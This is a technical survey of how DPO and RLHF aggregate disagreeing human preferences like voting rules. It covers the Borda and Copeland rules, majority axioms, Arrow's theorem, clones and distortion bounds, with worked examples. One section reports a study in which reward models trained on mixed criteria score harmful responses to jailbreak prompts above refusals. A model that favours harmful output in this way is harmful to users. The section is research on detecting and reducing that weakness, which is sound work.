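*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red and red to green. The table shows their votes and the policy DPO learns from them if raters compare all pairs equally often and the reference policy is uniform.

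| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer it to red | – | 3 | 0 |
| Voters who prefer it to blue | 2 | – | 2 |
| Voters who prefer it to green | 5 | 3 | – |
| Borda count | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Implicit reward, relative to green | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
| DPO probability at β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| DPO probability at β = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

DPO favours red, which has the highest Borda count, even though blue is the first choice of three voters out of five and beats each rival by a majority. All five voters prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green, and this outweighs red's loss to blue. The fitted scores predict that 58% of voters prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. At a beta of 0.1, an implicit reward gap of only 0.31 makes the policy almost certain to choose red.

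DPO's probability ratios follow the same order as the Borda scores but are not proportional to them, although Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* makes the common simplification that they are. Red's Borda count is 1.17 times blue's, but its probability ratio is 1.36 times blue's at a beta of 1 and 21 times blue's at a beta of 0.1. The probabilities themselves may follow a different order because they also depend on the reference policy.

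### The sampled responses help decide the winner

If the developers had not sampled green, the voters would have compared only red with blue. Blue would have won by three votes to two, and DPO would have given it a probability of 0.60 at a beta of 1 and 0.98 at 0.1. Adding green, which is nobody's favourite, makes red win, even though no voter has changed their mind.

Red's Borda score exceeds blue's by 0.5 × d(green) − 0.1, where d(green) is green's share of the sampled responses. Red therefore wins if green's share is above a fifth, and blue wins if it is below, whatever the shares of red and blue. This remains true even with unlimited labels.

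Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change in the sample reverses DPO's ranking. Half the raters give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Both groups label according to Bradley-Terry. DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sample, but ranks the first above the second when the third makes up 4%. This small change is enough because the first two responses are almost tied in head-to-head comparisons. With equal sampling, DPO prefers the first response, but it prefers the second if all raters become half as sharp.

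Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity to sampling in real opinions. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated the Borda scores. With equal sampling, the third option scored highest, although no group ranked it first. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability changed the winner. The researchers chose this question to illustrate the effect, so it does not show how often such reversals occur, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

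For language models, the responses being compared usually come from a model. If developers draw them from the reference policy, a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a random response from that policy. The Stanford chapter warns that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, and so change the implicit voting rule.

### Hidden context

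Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the theorem to more than differences between people. They define hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the day of the week, a passing error of judgment, and the instruction telling the rater what to look for. In their model, each label comes from a randomly drawn context, and the response with the higher value in that context wins. The probability that one response is preferred to another is then the share of contexts that favour it, and the fit ranks responses by Borda score across contexts.

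One example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The other 20% badly need the information. If one answer mentions the grant and the other omits it, the one that omits it wins 80% of comparisons, however much the grant matters to the minority.

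They also proved that a response's Borda score is its average percentile among the candidate responses, which are ranked separately by their values in each context. A student who can afford college only with the grant moves the answer up by the same number of places as one who finds it mildly useful, so ranking by average benefit can favour a different answer. The two rankings agree, however, if hidden context adds independent random errors with the same distribution to the value of every response.

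Because only ranks count, raters can gain by lying. If the three voters who prefer blue claimed to like green more than red, blue would win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

### A test on jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in practice using HH-RLHF, whose raters judged some conversations by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets is not told which criterion applied. The researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each kind of label and on the mixture. They tested these reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmful answer higher.

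| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-level distribution, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
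| Ten-level distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of label ranked the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. By the Borda theorem, this happens because the harmful answer, which does what the prompt asks, wins often enough on helpfulness to sometimes outrank the refusal despite its losses on harmlessness.

The experiment made this conflict stronger than it is in the original dataset, where the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion as the human rater. The results show that mixing criteria can make a reward model favour harmful answers, but they do not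 measure how many jailbreaks of deployed chatbots have this cause.

### Distributional preference learning

The last four rows of the table come from distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. It gives each response a distribution of possible values instead of a single score. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model predicts that y beats y' with probability

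Φ( (μ − μ') / √(s² + s'²) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed levels of value. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, as before.

A wide distribution indicates that hidden context may matter for that response. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise this for a whole dataset by the share of the variation in value that the responses explain. In the version that uses normal distributions, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria without any record of which one applied.

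Developers can then use the width of the distribution to rank responses cautiously. The cautious rows in the table rank each response by a value that it has only a 1% chance of falling below, which penalises answers that do very badly by one of the criteria. This lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the ten-level version, but helpfulness accuracy was two points lower than the standard model's. Ranking by the average of the distribution instead gave a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models' rankings and did not train a chatbot against the models.

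Distributional preference learning also assumes that the values of the two responses vary independently and follow a distribution of a given shape, which cannot be tested from the labels. An even split on one pair may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. Shirali and colleagues proved that no estimator that minimises an average loss over anonymous labels can reliably recover how much raters differ on a pair. They suggest collecting two labels from the same rater, which makes the variation measurable. DPO cannot represent how much a response's value varies between people, because the ratio of policy to reference probability gives only one number per response.

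### Majority-vote labels

Many developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority verdict, which changes the voting rule (Halpern et al.). Every preference probability becomes 1 or 0, so with equal sampling a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats by a majority. Ranking by that number is the Copeland rule.

In the colour example, blue beats both rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue now wins however the developers sample the responses. But the labels are now unanimous, so at any beta DPO moves towards always answering blue. A majority of 51% also counts as much as one of 99%. An automated judge that gives one fixed verdict per pair has the same effect.

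When each pair has only one human label, that label can differ from the majority preference. Suppose a separately drawn random voter labels each of the three colour pairs. Red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. On average, red wins 1.4 comparisons, blue 1.2 and green 0.4, which are the Borda counts divided by five. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, showed that RLHF respects majority preferences under certain assumptions, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the assumption as one evaluator per comparison. If the recorded labels form a consistent order, the fit follows them, but in the colour example those labels often differ from what most people prefer.

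Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers could postpone choosing a voting rule by training a model to predict the preference probability of each pair, then applying a rule to its predictions. This works for Borda, Copeland and any other rule that uses only how often each option beats each other option. It fails for rules that need whole rankings, such as counting first choices. For example, if one voter ranks three options B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts A first. If the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair still splits evenly, but one voter puts A first.

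### Broad acceptability and blandness

The Borda rule has a reasonable defence. Red is the first or second choice of all five voters, while blue is the last choice of two. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring a compromise that no group strongly objects to over an answer backed by a narrow majority. That may be a better aim than satisfying 60% of users when a single model must serve everyone.

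The Borda rule does not reliably protect minorities from serious harm. Shirali and colleagues consider two responses, where 90% of raters slightly prefer one and the remaining 10% find that same response offensive. The offensive response gets the higher Borda score, 0.53 against 0.47. With only two responses, the rule reduces to majority voting, and a rater who objects to a response, however strongly, can make it lose at most one comparison.

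Critics also complain that the rule favours bland answers, because an answer that everyone finds tolerable can beat one that some people love and others dislike. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the highest Borda score but the lowest average reward.

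The effect is tiny here, however, because medium summaries beat each alternative only 50.3% of the time. With a uniform reference, DPO gives them a probability of 0.34 when beta is 1 and 0.36 when beta is 0.1, so the policy still writes short and long summaries each almost as often as medium ones.

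## Which voting-theory criticisms apply to DPO, and when?

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should have whatever the votes. The Borda count breaks several well-known axioms, and critics conclude that DPO does too, because a theorem shows that DPO ranks responses by Borda score when every response can take any score and labels are plentiful. Real training often meets neither condition, which removes some violations and adds others. Most of the proofs concern RLHF reward models, but they carry over to DPO's implicit rewards because both methods minimise the same loss.

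### Majority rule

Three axioms concern majorities. They have nothing to do with Bayes consistency or H-consistency, which are properties of loss functions.

- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of the raters rank first must come first.
- Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every other by majority must come first.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form an order without cycles, the rule must return that order.

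DPO violates all of these axioms in the three-colour vote. Each requires blue to rank first, but DPO ranks red first, even with unlimited labels and a policy that can represent any distribution.

The violation can occur only when no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, because under such a model the Borda order and the majority order both follow the rewards. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is enough to rule it out. If a majority prefers y to y', this condition implies that y does at least as well as y' against every third response, so y has the higher Borda score. The colours example breaks the condition because 60% of voters prefer blue to red and all prefer red to green, but only 60% prefer blue to green.

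### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing such basic tests by looking at how developers collect labels. They assume that exactly one person compares each pair of responses. Under this assumption, as with majority-vote labels, the fit ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. They prove that the fit satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

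The proof relies on the loss having a finite minimum, but none exists when one response wins all its comparisons, because raising that response's score always lowers the loss. The conclusion still holds, since minimising the loss pushes the winner's score above all the others. Unanimity and majority consistency can still fail under the assumption. For example, if the three recorded labels on A, B and C form a cycle, all three responses get equal scores, even though the only label on each pair favours one of them.

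Xiao and colleagues support the assumption with descriptions of labelling practice, including OpenAI's 2022 account of RLHF, in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses. They do not test it on datasets. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses contrasting data from the Habermas Machine, a project on AI-assisted deliberation in which five people each ranked the same four statements.

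| Data | Labels on each pair | Does the assumption hold? | What the fit follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt, one labeller | 1 | Yes | One person's choice |
| OpenAI's 2022 rankings | 1 | Yes | One person's ranking |
| Several raters, only the majority verdict kept | 1 after merging | Yes, if the raters cover every pair | The majority verdicts |
| Best of many responses against the worst, chosen by a judge | 1 on one pair, 0 on the rest | No | The judge's choice of extremes |
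| Habermas Machine | 5 | No | A Borda count of five people |

So the assumption often holds, but usually because only one person labelled each pair. If two random raters agree 65% of the time, as in the original DPO experiments, one person's label contradicts the majority preference on 23% to 35% of pairs. The figure is 23% if raters split in the same proportion on every pair, and close to 35% if they are unanimous on some pairs and split almost evenly on the rest.

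When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority label. They prove that the resulting Copeland rule satisfies all three majority axioms and unanimity if every rater ranks all the responses and each response can take any score.

### How common are majority cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair of responses is tied, some reward scores the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. This condition is weaker than requiring the preferences to fit the Bradley-Terry model.

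They then estimated how likely a cycle is when each rater's ranking is uniformly random and independent of everyone else's. Of the 216 ways in which three raters can rank three responses, 12 produce a cycle, which is a probability of 1/18. A set of n responses contains n/3 separate triples, rounded down, so

chance of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − (17/18)^(n/3)

The lower bound on the chance of at least one cycle is 0.44 for 30 responses, 0.16 for nine (the most that OpenAI's labellers ranked) and 0.06 for four. The bound is loose because it uses only 10 of the 4,060 triples among 30 responses. On average, about 226 of the 4,060 would be cyclic, so the true chance of at least one cycle is much higher than 0.44.

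The assumption of random rankings matters more than the looseness. It means that raters have nothing in common, not even a preference for correct answers over gibberish. The Habermas Machine results allow a rough check. Nasipuri and colleagues report separate and combined error rates for unanimous pairs and other majority pairs, which imply that the five raters were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs. With random rankings, they would have been unanimous on 6%. Cycles should therefore be rarer among real raters than the formula suggests, even for questions chosen because people disagree about them.

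Liu and colleagues also prove a version in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and raters build their rankings from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The chance of a cycle still approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, but the guarantee is very weak for realistic numbers of responses. With three raters, 30 responses and weights that differ by up to a factor of two, the proof guarantees only a 0.07% chance of a cycle.

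These cycles also come from small panels rather than from the population's preferences. In this model, a rater ranks y above y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), which is the Bradley-Terry form with rewards log λ, and DPO would recover those rewards from enough labels. The result therefore shows that the majorities of a few raters can be cyclic by chance even when a reward describes the population's preferences exactly.

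These papers do not measure how often human judgments of language model responses form cycles, though that rate would do more than either theorem to settle when these criticisms apply. Liu and colleagues cite evidence of cycles in other real-world data and a simulation in which about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues removed cycles before fitting their models and do not report a count in their main results. Other researchers built the cyclic UltraFeedback datasets mentioned earlier to contain cycles. Most preference datasets could not reveal a majority cycle because they have only one pair of responses, or one person's ranking, per prompt.

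### When everyone agrees

Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if every rater prefers y to y', then y gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a baseline that every standard voting rule meets.

DPO also satisfies the Pareto criterion when each response can take any score. Suppose every rater has a consistent ranking with y above y'. Any rater who prefers y' to a third response also prefers y to that response, so y wins at least as often as y' against every other response. Since y also wins every direct comparison with y', its Borda score is higher.

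The guarantee no longer holds when the scores depend on shared parameters. For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's length and its accuracy. Four of five raters always prefer the longer answer, and one always prefers the shorter. When two answers are equally long, all five choose the more accurate one. The table shows the scores that minimise the logistic loss if raters compare all pairs equally often.

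| Response | Words | Accuracy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 70% | 0.47 |
| C | 600 | 90% | 1.69 |
| D | 600 | 91% | 1.66 |

All five raters prefer D to C, but the fit scores C higher. It adds 0.47 for every 100 words and subtracts 0.03 for every point of accuracy, although no rater dislikes accuracy. The raters always split four to one on length, whether the gap is 100 words or 500. A weighted sum cannot reproduce that, because it predicts much stronger agreement when the gap is five times as large. At 0.47 per 100 words, length alone would predict that 91% of raters prefer C to A, but the true figure is 80%. The longest answers are also the most accurate, so a negative weight on accuracy brings the prediction down to 84%. The unanimous preference for D pushes the accuracy weight up, but only weakly, because C and D differ by only one point of accuracy.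 If D were 92% accurate, the fit would rank it above C.

The error comes from the loss, not the class of rewards. Each rater's own ranking is a weighted sum of length and accuracy, and any of those five rewards would put D above C. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such cases exist for a wide range of losses. Their theorem covers every loss that is a function of the losing response's reward minus the winner's, falls below its value at zero somewhere, and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The logistic loss meets these conditions, as does the hinge loss, which is zero once the winner leads by a fixed margin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through the counterexample, which has six responses, two of them almost identical. The fit reverses the unanimous preference between those two, and so also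 breaks pairwise majority consistency.

In the linear model, a developer freezes a language model's internal features and trains only a final layer. In DPO, the closest match is a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the trained parameters, apart from a constant for each prompt. Real training usually adjusts the features as well. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that the failure extends to polynomial rewards of bounded degree and to ReLU neural networks of fixed width. Three raters and two features are enough to produce the failure.

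Both theorems prove that a reversal is possible, not that it is common. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals happen by training a linear Bradley-Terry reward on 500 of the Habermas Machine questions, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. It reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. Some of those majorities were probably three votes to two, which one more rater could have turned into a tie.

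### Repairs for unanimity

Nasipuri and colleagues summarise Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy for the failure of unanimity as balanced coverage. Each comparison has a direction, found by subtracting one response's features from the other's, and unanimity holds again if these directions are spread evenly over a sphere.

1. The loss on a label is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the winner's score minus the loser's. This equals −z/2 plus a term that depends only on the size of z.
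2. With evenly spread directions, the size term has the same average for every weight vector of a given length, so it cannot favour one direction of the weights over another.
3. The average of −z/2 is lowest when the fitted weights point along the sum of the raters' own weight vectors, each scaled to length one.
4. If every rater prefers y to y', each of those vectors gives y the higher score, and so does their sum.

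In the example, the weights on length of the four raters who like it and the one who dislikes it partly cancel out, while all five raters' small positive weights on accuracy add up, so the fit would rank D above C. Pairwise majority consistency still fails, because summing weight vectors can give a different ranking from a majority vote.

A developer could get closer to balance by choosing which responses to compare or by giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions. Both would be hard with hundreds of features, because most directions would have almost no comparisons and reweighting would give enormous weight to the few that exist.

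Ge and colleagues also proved that no rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity when its output has to be a linear reward. The guarantee for Xiao and colleagues' Copeland version therefore holds only when scores are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues propose filling the positions of the ranking one by one in Copeland order, and giving a position to a response only if some linear reward could rank it there without reversing a unanimous preference. This satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency if each rater's ranking could come from some linear reward.

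Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add an adjustable number to each response's linear reward, much as AuxDPO does, and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. Sometimes an adjustment is unavoidable. For example, if three responses have feature values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can rank the middle one first. But a linear reward can produce any order if there is at most one more response than there are features and the responses are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on).

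The adjustments exist only for responses in the dataset, so only the linear part applies to a new response. Their final method therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. On the Habermas Machine data, the linear part reversed 0.44% of unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the other majority pairs. But the researchers counted reversals on the same pairs they used for fitting, so the improvement may not carry over to new statements.

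### Near-copies

Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and the number of wordings in a dataset is weak evidence of what people want. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang defined an axiom for this case in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and changes no other reward by more than δ.

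They proved that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test, as the colour vote shows. Suppose developers add a shade of blue so close to the original that voters treat the two alike. Red's implicit reward relative to green falls from 1.55 to 1.08, and blue's falls from 1.24 to 0.98. Making the shades more similar does not shrink the change. With three extra shades of blue, blue overtakes red, because green's share of the sample falls to a sixth, below the fifth that red needs to win. Adding three shades of red instead would also make red lose to blue.

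Their remedy weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. It multiplies each pair's contribution to the loss by both responses' weights, and adds a small penalty, weighted the same way, to keep the scores finite. Near-copies split one region, so four shades of blue together count about as much as one. The proof requires raters' preferences to change gradually with distance. That is doubtful for text, where adding "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer while barely changing its position in many embeddings.

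The weighting also replaces one arbitrary quantity with another. Red now wins if green's region fills more than a fifth of the space, and the size of that region depends on the embedding. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of deciding which responses count as close. This may still be an improvement, since developers can inspect and debate an embedding more easily than the accidents of sampling. Procaccia and colleagues add that ignoring copies is not always desirable, because extra responses can be informative when the dataset is unrepresentative.

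### How preference learning differs from an election

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) list differences between elections and RLHF that affect how far these axioms apply. An election has a fixed set of candidates, and theorists often assume that each voter ranks all of them. A language model can produce an unlimited number of responses, each rater sees only a few of them, and the reward has to score responses that nobody has rated.

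A prompt has unlimited possible responses, so "beats every other response" is meaningful only relative to a sample. When votes are sparse, many prompts have a single labelled pair, so the majority axioms constrain almost nothing on any one prompt. Disagreement among raters still affects the model, because a network applies what it learns on one prompt to others. If raters who like long answers label some prompts and raters who like short ones label the rest, the network blends their preferences even though no pair received conflicting labels. For such data, the results on shared parameters are closer to practice than the Condorcet examples.

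Dai and Fleisig restate the axioms for this setting. Their version of unanimity requires that if every voter in the population values one response above another by more than a given margin, the learned scores also differ by more than that margin, even for responses and voters absent from the training data. Their version of Condorcet consistency replaces the majority with the average over voters, which changes the axiom more than they acknowledge. If three people gain 0.1 from a response and two lose 1, a majority prefers it but the average is negative. Pairwise labels do not reveal this average, so no method that learns only from them could be guaranteed to satisfy the restated axiom.

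They also consider strategic voting less pressing for RLHF than for elections, because there are so many possible responses and the output is a scoring function. They cite an analysis by Hardt and colleagues in which shifting a classifier substantially required about 10% of the people supplying data to coordinate.

Another difference is that a language model can vary its answers instead of choosing a winner. Xiao and colleagues argue that if three of five raters prefer one response, the model should give it 60% of the time. When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, they divide the raters into groups whose preferences do fit it, match each group's preferences and average the results by group size. The outcome depends on the grouping, although they claim it does not. For example, four raters might rank "dog", "cat" and "feline" in the orders dog, cat, feline; dog, feline, cat; cat,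 feline, dog; and feline, cat, dog. The raters split evenly on every pair, so treating them as one group gives each answer a probability of one third. Treating each rater as a separate group gives "dog" a probability of one half and the others one quarter each.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Arrow's impossibility theorem (1951) is the best-known result in social choice, and people often cite it to argue that aligning AI with a group is impossible. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theorem's conditions for this setting. The theorem covers rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent group ranking. No such rule can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two options,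 and avoid having a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's.

DPO with unrestricted scores respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate the condition on pairs, as it does in the colour vote when adding green changes the order of red and blue. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they also use that name for the property of choice models that splits votes between synonyms. Replacing the Borda count with the Copeland rule, or any other non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimity, cannot remove this dependence on other options for all possible votes. A dataset in which one person ranks all the responses to a prompt avoids the dependence, but only because that person becomes the dictator for the prompt.

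The Copeland rule satisfies the majority axioms and unanimity when scores are unrestricted, so the theorem does not imply that DPO must violate them. The theorem also does not show that public input to AI is futile. Dai and Fleisig call a similar conclusion about democracy naive, because the axioms that matter depend on the decision.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings. If the options lie along a line, and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction, an odd number of voters can never produce a majority cycle. Ranking by majority then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. The colour vote fits this pattern, with the colours in the order blue, red, green, so a ranking that met every condition was available. DPO missed it because of the rule built into its loss.

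## How much average benefit can be lost when people disagree?

A developer may care less about which voting axioms a rule satisfies than about how much the chosen responses benefit the model's users. DPO can do badly by that measure even with unlimited labels and a policy that can represent any distribution, because a label records which response a rater prefers but not by how much.

### Even votes that hide unequal benefit

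Suppose each response gives each rater a benefit between 0 and 1, and each rater chooses by a Bradley-Terry model based on their own benefits. Fixing the scale means that rater sharpness can no longer disappear into the rewards, so it needs its own symbol, η. A rater prefers y to y' with probability

σ( η × (benefit of y − benefit of y') )

At η = 4.6, a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. The table shows three populations with this sharpness.

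| Population | p(A over B) | Average benefit of A | Average benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values both at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% value A at 1 and B at 0; 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.109 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.087 |
| The same, with A and B swapped | 0.50 | 0.087 | 0.20 |

In the second population, the 20% who love A choose it 99% of the time and everyone else chooses it 38% of the time, which splits the vote evenly. A's fans care roughly nine times as strongly as the others, but the logistic curve flattens as the gap in benefit grows. Their choice rate is therefore only 49 points from an even split, compared with 12 points for the others, so four of the others can cancel out one fan.

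DPO gives A and B the same implicit reward in all three populations. The populations produce identical data, so no other method could do better from these labels alone. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every link function except a straight line. With a straight line, the average difference in benefit could be calculated exactly from the vote.

### Why aim for the average?

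Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the natural target for a single policy. They group raters into types with different reward functions. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't change its labels, so it shouldn't change the ranking produced by combining the types' rewards. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) meets this requirement.

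For example, suppose one type values A at 2 and B at 0, and another values A at 1 and B at 2. A rule that maximises the reward of the worse-off type favours A, by 1 to 0. Adding 5 to both of the first type's rewards makes the same rule favour B, by 2 to 1. Maximising the product of the rewards (Nash welfare) also switches from A to B. The average favours A both times. Unequal weights would count some people more than others, which Shirali and colleagues say needs a strong justification. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also targets the average, but for a different reason, arguing that widely accepted axioms justify adding up people's utilities.

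This shows what comparisons can support, but not what is fair. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first response. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged groups.

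### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss using distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means a method can deliver as little as a third of the best achievable average benefit.

The idea of distortion comes from voting theory. If voters always rank options by how much they value them, the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least with the square of the number of options, and the Borda count's distortion is unbounded. Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds because their raters choose with some randomness. A rater who barely prefers A sometimes votes for B, so vote frequencies carry information about how strong the preference is. The loss grows with η, the raters' sharpness,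 because sharper raters reveal less of this information. When all raters share one reward, however, sharper raters are better.

The central step in their proofs replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. At η = 4.6, the curve's steepest slope is 1.15 per unit of benefit, at a gap of zero, and its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1 is 0.49. It follows that

p(y over y') − 0.5 ≤ 1.15 × (average benefit of y) − 0.49 × (average benefit of y')

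If y wins at least half the votes, the left side is at least zero, so y' has at most 1.15/0.49 = 2.34 times the average benefit of y. For any sharpness the factor is

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

which is close to half the sharpness once η is large.

If each rater gives only one label, no rule can guarantee a smaller factor than this. The proof extends the example of a population with passionate fans to many responses. A small minority loves one response, everybody else slightly likes all the others, and the labels split evenly on every pair. A rule can therefore only guess which response the minority loves, and with many candidates it will almost always guess wrong. Nash learning, a game-theoretic method, achieves the factor exactly.

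### DPO without a penalty

As beta falls to zero, DPO puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is then at least about η when raters are very sharp, and at most the square of the factor above. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper limit to twice the factor, which almost closes the gap between the two limits when η is large.

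If the Borda winner beats the most beneficial response head to head, the factor of 2.34 applies directly. If not, the winner must win at least half its comparisons with the remaining responses, so their average benefit is at most 2.34 times the winner's. The winner must also do at least as well against them as the most beneficial response does, which limits that response's lead over their average to another 2.34 times the winner's benefit. Adding these two limits gives the factor of 4.69.

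| Sharpness η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | DPO's limit, Gölz and colleagues | DPO's limit, Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer limit is tighter than the older one only when raters' sharpness η is above about 3.8. At η = 1, the older limit guarantees that DPO loses at most about 15% of the achievable benefit.

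DPO can still do worse than the best possible guarantee. The next example adapts one that Alipour and Goyal built for the Copeland rule, with η = 4.6.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 20% of raters | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit to 15% of raters | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Benefit to 65% of raters | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average benefit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| Borda score, equal sampling | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
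| Borda score, 96% of samples are B | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.508 |

When all responses are sampled equally often, DPO picks A, the most beneficial response. If nearly all the sampled responses are B, a response's Borda score depends almost entirely on how often raters prefer it to B. C beats B with 51% of the vote because most raters like C slightly, while A only ties with B. DPO then always answers with C, and people get about a third of the benefit that A would have given them.

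Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136, or about 9%. These questions have only a handful of fixed options, so the share may differ in other settings.

Switching to majority-vote labels, and so to the Copeland rule, doesn't improve the guarantee, because Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper limit for both rules. They also prove that any deterministic rule that uses only rounded vote margins has a distortion of at least about five eighths of η when raters are very sharp. Matching the best guarantee from such data would therefore require a rule that mixes several responses.

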